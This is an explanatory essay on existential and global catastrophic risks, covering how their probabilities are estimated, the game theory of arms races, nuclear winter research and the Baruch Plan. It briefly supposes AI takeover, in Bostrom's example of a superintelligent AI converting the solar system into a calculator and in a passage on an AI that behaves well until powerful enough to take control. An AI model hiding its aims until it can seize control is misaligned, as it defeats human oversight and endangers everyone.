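# Existential risks from technological innovation and how global governance could address them

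## What an existential risk is and why one country cannot remove it alone

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Philosophers, scientists and some United Nations bodies use the term for the worst that nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do. These dangers cross borders, so people who worry about them tend to look to treaties and international institutions. States have already outlawed biological weapons, tried to stop the spread of nuclear ones and cut back the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with very uneven results. They are now arguing about AI, where many poorer countries complain instead that they get too little of the new technology.

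Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft harms one person, who can recover. Genocide can destroy a whole people. A thinning ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can repair the damage or cope with it. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which means it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom kept the core of this definition and specified three outcomes that qualify besides extinction: a permanent stall in progress, an advanced civilisation that turns out irreparably bad, and the later ruin of a good one. A repressive world regime that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore count, even if it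 killed no one.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. The threshold for such harm is a matter of convention. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation later set it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which many researchers now use as shorthand. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, puts deaths from Covid-19 at 7 million, or as many as 20 million on higher estimates. Twenty million deaths exceeds the first threshold but is only about a fortieth of the second. The 1918 influenza also fell short of the second threshold, killing 5.4% of the people then alive on the highest estimate.

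A regional nuclear war is an example of a global catastrophic risk. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, though it might destroy the cities it hit. Later climate modelling suggests much wider harm. One team, whose work is reviewed in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), estimates that over 2 billion people could die, most of them from crop failure caused by smoke in the atmosphere, but another team predicts far less soot. Even under the worse estimate, billions of people would survive and could rebuild. Bostrom's example of an existential risk is an AI far more intelligent than people, whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, leaving no one to rebuild.

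Bostrom explains why the definition depends on whether humanity can recover by using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the wars was bigger, because killing the last 1% also eliminates humanity's whole future. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living at any one time, for the billion years that Earth may stay habitable, would have 10^18 years of life in total, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. This calculation counts a possible life in the far future as equal to a life now, which many people reject. Bostrom replies that many other moral views also condemn letting humanity end. That seems right, but not all of those views give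 preventing extinction such high priority over everything else.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the threshold for existential risk needlessly high and so puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that an "endurable" disaster can still be unacceptable, but he also described the world wars and AIDS as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, so the objection to his ranking has some merit. Sundaram and Mani define existential risk more plainly, as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, which is a working definition a disaster agency could use. It leaves out lost "potential", which nobody can identify without first deciding what a good future would be.

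### Why researchers rank technology above nature

Humans have survived hundreds of thousands of years of eruptions, impacts and epidemics, which limits how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes can plausibly be. If that risk were one in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about two in a billion. The true figure is almost certainly lower, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put it below one in 870,000, based on the survival of the whole genus *Homo*. Direct observation also helps to estimate the risk from asteroids. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, monitoring programmes have worked out the paths of 95% of those more than a kilometre across.

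No such ceiling exists for new inventions. Before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study of whether the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but past experience was no help in answering the question. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. He also argues that the usual way of managing danger, which is to watch what goes wrong and fix it, fails for this class of risk because nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

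This argument is weaker than it sometimes sounds. An invention's lack of a track record removes a reason for comfort but doesn't make it dangerous, so the danger still has to be shown case by case. Humanity's record of surviving natural hazards is also less reassuring than it seems. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that only survivors are around to read that record, which may make nature look safer than it is. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's caution that the record ignores how natural shocks would interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation, such as its reliance on electricity grids, which early humans did not have. Mani, in earlier work with Cassidy, complained that low estimates of the risk from giant eruptions lead funders to neglect them. ÓhÉigeartaigh nonetheless finds little sign that any natural hazard could kill everyone soon, and much deeper uncertainty about engineered pathogens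 and AI.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A hazard alone does not make a disaster. In an earthquake the hazard is the shaking. Weak buildings are a vulnerability, and exposure is the fact that those buildings stand in an earthquake zone. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 2018, carry this scheme over from disaster studies to the end of humanity:

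Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody has real numbers to put into this formula. The factors are multiplied to show that lowering any one of them lowers the overall risk, so a government that can't stop a volcano from erupting can still prepare other sources of food. But preparation would hardly matter if a physics experiment destroyed the planet, and Liu and colleagues accept that only prevention counts for hazards of that size.

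They complain that researchers focus too much on single events of that kind. A "boring apocalypse" is a slower collapse in which several ordinary weaknesses combine. Some weaknesses exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of food supplies for a long volcanic winter. Others come from careless construction, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops, or security flaws in the chips inside most computers. Governments even keep some on purpose. A government that keeps its nuclear force ready to launch on a warning that could be false accepts a higher chance of accidental war in exchange for a more convincing threat.

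In a hypothetical case, a disease attacks a staple crop that much of the world grows in nearly identical form. Exporting countries ban sales abroad, no international body has the authority to share out what is left, and people who distrust their governments ignore the rationing. Each of these failures has happened somewhere in a milder form, and none is an apocalypse on its own. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the scheme to include amplification, in which the system enlarges a shock, and latent risk, which builds up now but becomes active only when conditions change, for instance after another catastrophe.

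Studies of past civilisations, on which Liu and colleagues draw, suggest that small shocks can bring down a fragile society, but those societies were regional, and people elsewhere carried on. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it implausible that pollution, soil erosion and resource depletion would lead directly to full extinction, although he thinks disease could contribute to it in combination with other factors. The boring apocalypse therefore explains convincingly how a global catastrophe might happen, but extending it to human extinction is much more speculative. It still points to a practical gap in governance, as Sundaram and Mani, drawing on Kemp and Rhodes's survey of international law, report that governments mostly deal with catastrophic hazards one at a time, often without clear means of enforcement, and govern the underlying vulnerabilities even less well.

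### Why states do too little on their own

Safety from extinction is a global public good. One country can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and countries that haven't paid for it still benefit. Economists expect markets to supply too little of such goods, and states face the same temptation to let others pay. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world. A country that receives a twentieth of the benefit gains 5, so it loses by paying alone, even though the world would gain 90 overall. Bostrom adds that most of the beneficiaries have not been born. Even a world government would therefore have reason to spend too little, because it would answer to the people alive today.

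A country can gain from developing a risky technology even when the expected harm to the world is far greater than the benefit, because the country bears only part of that harm. For example, if an invention brings its developer's country 10 units of benefit and does the world 100 units of expected harm, a country that bears a twentieth of the harm loses 5 units and is still 5 better off for going ahead.

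How hard the problem is depends on how the contributions add up. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), distinguishes goods that need a single best effort, goods that depend on the sum of all efforts and goods that depend on the weakest link. In mathematical terms, the amount of safety follows the largest contribution, the total or the smallest. A commentary written just after the Bali climate conference of 2007, Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, supplies an example of each:

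- **Single best effort.** Astronomers discover that a huge asteroid will hit Earth in 25 years. One rich country could pay to deflect it, and would have every reason to do so even if nobody else helped.
- **Sum of efforts.** Greenhouse gases from every country end up in the same atmosphere. The two largest emitters, the United States and China, each caused no more than a quarter of the problem at the time, and every country would rather that the others did the cutting.
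- **Weakest link.** Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it survived. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, when Somalia still had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and the commentary doubts that the world could repeat the achievement today.

Banning a dangerous technology is harder than eradicating smallpox, though in both cases a single country could undo everyone else's efforts. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had good reason to do the same, but a country has more reason than ever to keep a powerful weapon when all the others have given it up. Barrett devotes a separate chapter to mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do".

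The table below shows that temptation for two rival states, each of which can race to build a risky technology or hold back. The numbers are illustrative and only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

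A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 when they could both have had 3. Foreseeing this outcome is not enough to prevent it. Bostrom observes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

Inspection can change these payoffs. If each state would discover the other's racing early enough to respond, neither could get the 4 for racing alone. A state that started racing would get 2, because the other would race too, so holding back would never be the worse choice. This depends on inspectors working quickly and governments believing them.

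The payoffs in the table also depend on what each government believes about the danger. A government that expects the technology to destroy whoever builds it no longer sees a payoff of 4 for winning the race. It would stay out without a treaty, but would badly want one to keep everyone else out. A government that thinks it can win and survive sees the payoffs as printed. Two states can therefore be playing different games over the same technology, which makes the dispute about evidence part of the bargaining.

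### Governance, verification and development

Global governance means the treaties, institutions, norms and shared procedures by which states act together without a world government. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that the parties keep an agreement. How easy that is depends on the technology. A nuclear weapon requires weapons-grade material, which is rare and expensive to make, so inspectors have something to look for. Bostrom worries about a future discovery that would let almost anyone cause enormous harm with ordinary materials. Guarding against that could mean watching everyone in the world, and he admits that such a system might itself become an existential risk by making some tyranny permanent.

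Sustainable development means meeting present needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. Since 2015 the UN has expressed this aim in 17 Sustainable Development Goals, covering areas such as poverty, health and education. Preventing extinction should be part of sustainable development, because it protects the existence of later generations, and Bostrom would even redefine sustainability around avoiding existential catastrophe. But a rule that slows a dangerous technology may also slow a useful one, and the countries that most need the useful technology have had little part in research on these risks. Sundaram and Mani trace 64.8% of the published literature on existential and global catastrophic risk to authors in the United States and Britain, and 1.1% to authors in Africa.

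So for each technology, we need to find out whether the danger is real and how good the evidence is. We also need to know what states agreed to do, whether anyone can check that they are doing it, and who lost or gained from the agreement.

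## How the probabilities are estimated and what they are worth

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by counting past cases. Every published figure depends partly on judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord published his own estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament, and AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. The US government also commissioned a review, which gave no probability for AI.

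### Toby Ord's table

The best-known figures are from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. He gave AI the largest share, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers at one in thirty each. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change are about one in a thousand each, and for all natural hazards together about one in ten thousand.

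Ord read the research on each hazard and then guessed its probability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he split the AI figure into a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive the transition. Multiplying them gives 10%. This makes his reasoning easy to follow, but neither number comes from data. Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his figure for AI is compatible with anything from about 3% to 30%.

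In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emission scenarios had become less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He did not issue a new table of estimates.

### The forecasting tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades checking experts' predictions against events and found that some people, now called superforecasters, are unusually accurate on questions about the next few months or years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other hazards for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone and then argued in teams over four months.

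The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. They could not practically do this for distant questions such as extinction, so on those they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say and for writing explanations that others found persuasive. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

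The median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) repeated the 0.38% figure. Individual answers were much further apart. Excluding the few people who answered zero, the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

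The two groups argued for four months but barely moved towards each other. They did agree that natural hazards have about a 0.004% chance of causing extinction, probably because geology and astronomy provide evidence about these hazards.

In 2025, the Institute checked the questions that had come due and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. These results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower figure because of their better general record, although predicting how fast AI learns mathematics is different from predicting whether it will kill anyone.

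### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, whose survey Katja Grace leads, has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, the team wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

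For one question, respondents estimated how likely it is that AI will eventually wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 edition. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that respondents agreed little, with a quarter answering 1% or less and another quarter answering 25% or more.

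Answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 some respondents got the general question and others a narrower one, about extinction or disempowerment through a failure to control AI. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one, even though the narrower outcome is part of the general one and so can't be more likely. The forecasts of AI progress have a similar problem. In the latest edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

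Language models give more uniform answers than human researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question to 241 models. Their median answer was also 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers of 2023. The matching median is not independent confirmation. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have already written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

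### The official American review

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards and assesses both the likelihood of each hazard and the quality of the evidence on it.

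They give rates for the hazards that have a good record. An asteroid about three kilometres across hits Earth roughly once every ten million years, and a supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years. For nuclear war, they report published estimates for this century that run from negligible to more than 80%, a range too wide to be of much use. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and give no figure, because they found little data or rigorous modelling. They also found little evidence on the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen.

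Willis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, partly because technology is changing quickly and global governance is immature. One can defend the claim that risk is rising without knowing how high it is, just as one can say that speeding up on ice makes a crash more likely without knowing by how much.

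### The figures side by side

In the table, "history" marks estimates made before 2025, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. AIRO, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, is a new project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports AIRO's early results.

| Danger | Ord, 2020 (history): one author's judgement of existential catastrophe within a century | Tournament, 2022 (history): median forecast of extinction by 2100, superforecasters / experts | RAND, 2024 (history): review of evidence | Newer figures |
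|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 10% | 0.38% / 3% | No figure | 10%: median of surveyed researchers, extinction or disempowerment, no deadline (AI Impacts, answers from December 2024, published 2026). Under 5%: about a billion deaths by 2050 (AIRO, 2026) |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% / 1% | No figure | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% / 0.55% | Negligible to over 80% that a nuclear war occurs this century | – |
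| Climate change | 0.1% | – | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | – |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.004% / 0.004% | Supereruption about every 15,000 years | – |
| All causes | 17% | 1% / 6% | No total | 8.5%: catastrophe by 2050 (AIRO, 2026) |

Comparing figures across a row can mislead, because RAND gives the chance that a hazard occurs and Ord gives the chance that it ruins humanity's future. A supereruption every 15,000 years means a chance of about 0.67% per century. Ord put the existential risk from supervolcanoes at one in 10,000 per century, or 0.01%. The two figures imply that about one supereruption in 67 would be an existential catastrophe. Geologists can estimate how often volcanoes erupt, but the share of supereruptions that would be existential catastrophes again depends on a judgement about whether people would recover.

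### From a century to a year

Ord's one in six leaves a five in six chance of getting through the century. Assume that the yearly risk, *p*, never changes. Humanity then has to survive a hundred years in a row, so:

(1 − p)^100 = 5/6

p = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18% a year

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be 0.0018 × 8.2 billion, or about 15 million deaths a year, roughly double all the recorded deaths from Covid-19. If the risk were ten times lower, at one in sixty per century, the yearly risk would be 0.017% and the expected toll 1.4 million, not far above the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. These expected tolls are averages over possible outcomes, and in almost every year the actual toll would be zero.

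The gap between the tournament's estimates of extinction risk from AI has a similar effect. A 3% chance by 2100 means about 246 million expected deaths at today's population, and a 0.38% chance means about 31 million. Either number would justify a serious research programme. But a government deciding whether to halt a useful technology would want to know which was right, and the tournament's results don't show that.

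### Can anyone be good at this?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of extinction by AI should not inform policy. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* first appeared in 2024, and they reposted it in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. An insurer can base a probability on accident records, and an astronomer can calculate one from orbits, but extinction by AI has no such record and no theory precise enough to replace one. The estimates are therefore guesses, and people tend to trust them more than they should because they look like the other kinds of probability.

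A good record on other questions doesn't help much when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. That result would occur 37% of the time if the forecaster was right, and 90% of the time if the true chance was 0.1%. So after a hundred questions, we still couldn't confidently detect a tenfold overestimate.

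AIRO is an attempt to get round this problem. Its systems also forecast smaller AI disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, which happen often enough or soon enough for the forecasts to be checked. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from these. That could work if large AI disasters are scaled-up versions of small ones, as large earthquakes are. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control would break that pattern, and judging whether such behaviour is plausible requires technical evidence rather than forecasting skill.

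Defenders of the estimates also say that governments can't avoid them. A minister who spends nothing on a danger has in effect treated its probability as close to zero, and stating a figure at least lets other people argue with it. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these figures to justify restricting people's freedom, not to forecasting in general. They argue that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, and that a panel's estimate of 3% is not such a reason.

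### Who answers, and what they are asked

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them took an existential-risk perspective. If others like him also declined, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that people underrate the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings. Her team kept the 2023 invitation vague about the topic and paid people to take part, which should reduce the bias toward worried respondents, but Dietterich's refusal shows that these steps can't remove it.

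The sample may also be skewed in the other direction. The survey team believes that it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and some of them are much more pessimistic than the median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, putting the risk of extinction at about 50%, and cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Nine in ten invited researchers did not respond, so nobody knows whether the sample is too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

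Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Both results can be right, since the samples and methods differ, and a person can think a disaster possible without dwelling on it. Still, a 10% chance of the end of humanity ought to outweigh most other worries, so the fact that so few people named it suggests that many respondents are not very sure of their figure.

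Polls of smaller groups are just as divided. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate.

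It can also be unclear what outcome a probability refers to. "Severe disempowerment" could mean enslavement, or a comfortable life in which machines make all the important decisions. The threshold for harm varies too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is a hundredth of Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe. With the bar set there, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, a result that sounds far more alarming than any other survey's.

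The period an estimate covers can also get lost when others repeat it. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The same week Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Irish Times seems to have merged the two claims, reporting a chance above 10% by the 2030 football World Cup. The shorter period more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

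### Thorstad's case that the risks are exaggerated

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks* that the leading estimates are much higher than the arguments for them justify. To kill everyone, an engineered pathogen would have to reach isolated populations as well as cities, and very few people have ever wanted that outcome. Thorstad finds little in Ord's book to justify its estimate of one in thirty for this risk. Researchers sometimes reply that describing a scenario in detail would help somebody carry it out. Withholding the details is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking the estimate. Thorstad also thinks that Ord's discussion of climate change identifies no convincing route to extinction, and so doesn't support Ord's estimate of one in a thousand.

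Ord's defenders can answer that small probabilities need evidence too. Anyone who puts the chance of climate change ruining humanity's future below one in a thousand is claiming to know with confidence how societies would behave on a much hotter planet. This is a fair reply for climate change, where the physics is known but the social consequences are uncertain. It fails as a general rule because it would give every imaginable danger a probability of at least one in a thousand, and a long enough list of dangers would then imply that catastrophe is nearly certain.

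In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad accepts the high figures for the sake of argument and asks what follows from them. Suppose that every century carries the same risk *r* and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then:

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of one in six, that comes to 5*v*, or five centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to 6*v*, and the gain of one century's worth is the same whatever the value of *r*. So a high risk does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable, because a species in that much danger probably won't last long even if it survives this century. The enormous values that Bostrom calculates also require the danger to fall sharply and stay low once humanity gets through the present period. Ord believes it will, but his table gives no evidence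 for this.

### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, attribute the problem to how existential risk is defined. They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: transhumanism, which values the move to posthuman forms of life; total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of wellbeing; and strong longtermism, which gives the far future priority over the present. On Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war, a grouping most people would surely find strange.

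Few people share all three beliefs. In one survey Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they worry that its holders could recommend dangerous measures in the name of safety. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good, and they want the public to have a say in that question.

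The criticism applies much more to some estimates than to others. Ord's one in six is the probability of losing humanity's long-term potential, so readers with a different idea of that potential should arrive at a different number. The tournament used a count of survivors as its measure, and a utilitarian and a Buddhist can agree on whether fewer than 5,000 people are left. But values can still affect which dangers researchers study and which experts they invite.

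### What a government can take from the numbers

Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all rank AI as the most likely of the named causes of extinction or existential catastrophe, and natural hazards as the least likely. Their agreement lends some support to giving technology more attention than asteroids, but less than three independent opinions would, because these people read much of the same literature. The ranking also depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI about 2%. A government that cares mainly about mass death might therefore set different priorities from one that cares mainly about extinction, even if both trusted the same forecasters.

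Small differences between estimates carry almost no information. The rise in the AI researchers' median from 5% to 10% may reflect real alarm, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10 is the next one after 5. It would be a mistake to tighten or relax a rule because of a change this small.

Willis and colleagues recommend that governments draw up plans where good evidence supports the assessment and fund research where it doesn't. This works well for asteroids because astronomers can find the dangerous ones decades before impact. With AI and engineered pathogens, research might not resolve how large the risk is before the danger arrives, and a government may have to decide on restrictions while experts' estimates still differ by a factor of ten. It would then have to judge the specific ways a technology could cause disaster, and what society would lose by taking a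 precaution if the fear turned out to be wrong.

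## Nuclear weapons, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the cities hit in a nuclear war. In the worst estimates, what scientists call nuclear winter would later cause far more deaths from hunger, many of them in countries that took no part in the fighting.

### Soot, cold and hunger

Burning cities give off soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, where soot can stay for years. Sunlight heats the black particles, which makes them rise higher. They spread around the world and block sunlight, so the ground cools, less rain falls and harvests shrink. Smoke from large wildfires has reached the stratosphere and stayed there for months, so observations as well as computer models support this part of the theory.

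In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled six nuclear wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Common Dreams (2022) reported that the war between the United States and Russia would reduce the world's calorie production by about 90% around four years afterwards. Xia and colleagues found that more than 5 million tonnes of soot would leave almost every country short of food. Livestock and fish could not replace the lost crops, and wasting less food would help only a little. On these estimates, some people would survive even the worst of the wars, so it would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity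 never recovered.

Cold countries would fare especially badly. Speakers at a meeting in June 2026 presented models in which staple crops in the Nordic countries fail almost completely for up to five years, according to *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organisation. Ports that seldom freeze could also ice over, which would hold up food imports.

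These results all depend on how much soot gets high enough:

soot in the stratosphere = material burned × share that turns to soot × share that rises high enough

Suppose the fires make 6 million tonnes of soot. If 80% reaches the stratosphere, that is 4.8 million tonnes, close to the amount from the smallest war in Xia's study. If 5% does, it is 0.3 million tonnes, and the cooling would be slight.

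In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory argued for something like the lower figure. The team simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and colleagues objected that the team had modelled a suburb, which contains much less fuel than a crowded South Asian city. The sceptics can also point to Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991. Some nuclear winter researchers had feared that those fires would damage the climate far beyond the Gulf, but the smoke didn't rise high enough. However, scattered oil fires are a poor model of a burning city.

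Much of the alarming research comes from a small group of people. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for instance, reuses climate simulations led by Charles Bardeen, another of Xia's co-authors. A mistake about soot could therefore affect several papers that look independent. But *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that nobody knows how much smoke a war would produce or how high it would rise, so nobody can promise that most people would survive.

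The United Nations last published a full study of the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted for a new one, proposed by Ireland and New Zealand. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, China voted in favour and the United States abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists. In October 2025 their chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that one group was working on the physical effects of explosions, another on direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and a third on the resulting damage to economies and governments (Cetto 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*).

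The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and had sessions scheduled in Geneva in September. It must report to the General Assembly in 2027. Its task includes identifying where scientists agree and where they need more research, and doing so for soot would be valuable in itself.

### The plan for international ownership

Within months of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government was looking for a way to control the new weapon. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, headed a committee on the question. Most of the ideas came from its board of advisers, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March 1946.

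The advisers started from the fact that the same uranium and plants can be used to produce electricity or bombs. If governments owned the plants and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. A government that changed its mind would already have everything it needed to build a bomb.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run all dangerous nuclear operations, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. An enrichment plant in anyone else's hands would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, other countries would know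 at once and would have plants on their own territory.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept international ownership and added penalties. His plan would have worked in this order:

1. States sign a treaty that creates the Authority, and it surveys the world's uranium.
2. The Authority takes over the dangerous plants, and its inspectors go wherever they need to in search of secret ones.
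3. Any state that seizes a plant or builds a bomb faces certain punishment. The permanent members of the Security Council can't use their veto to protect themselves or their friends.
4. Once all this works, the United States stops making bombs, gets rid of those it has and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then agree on controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

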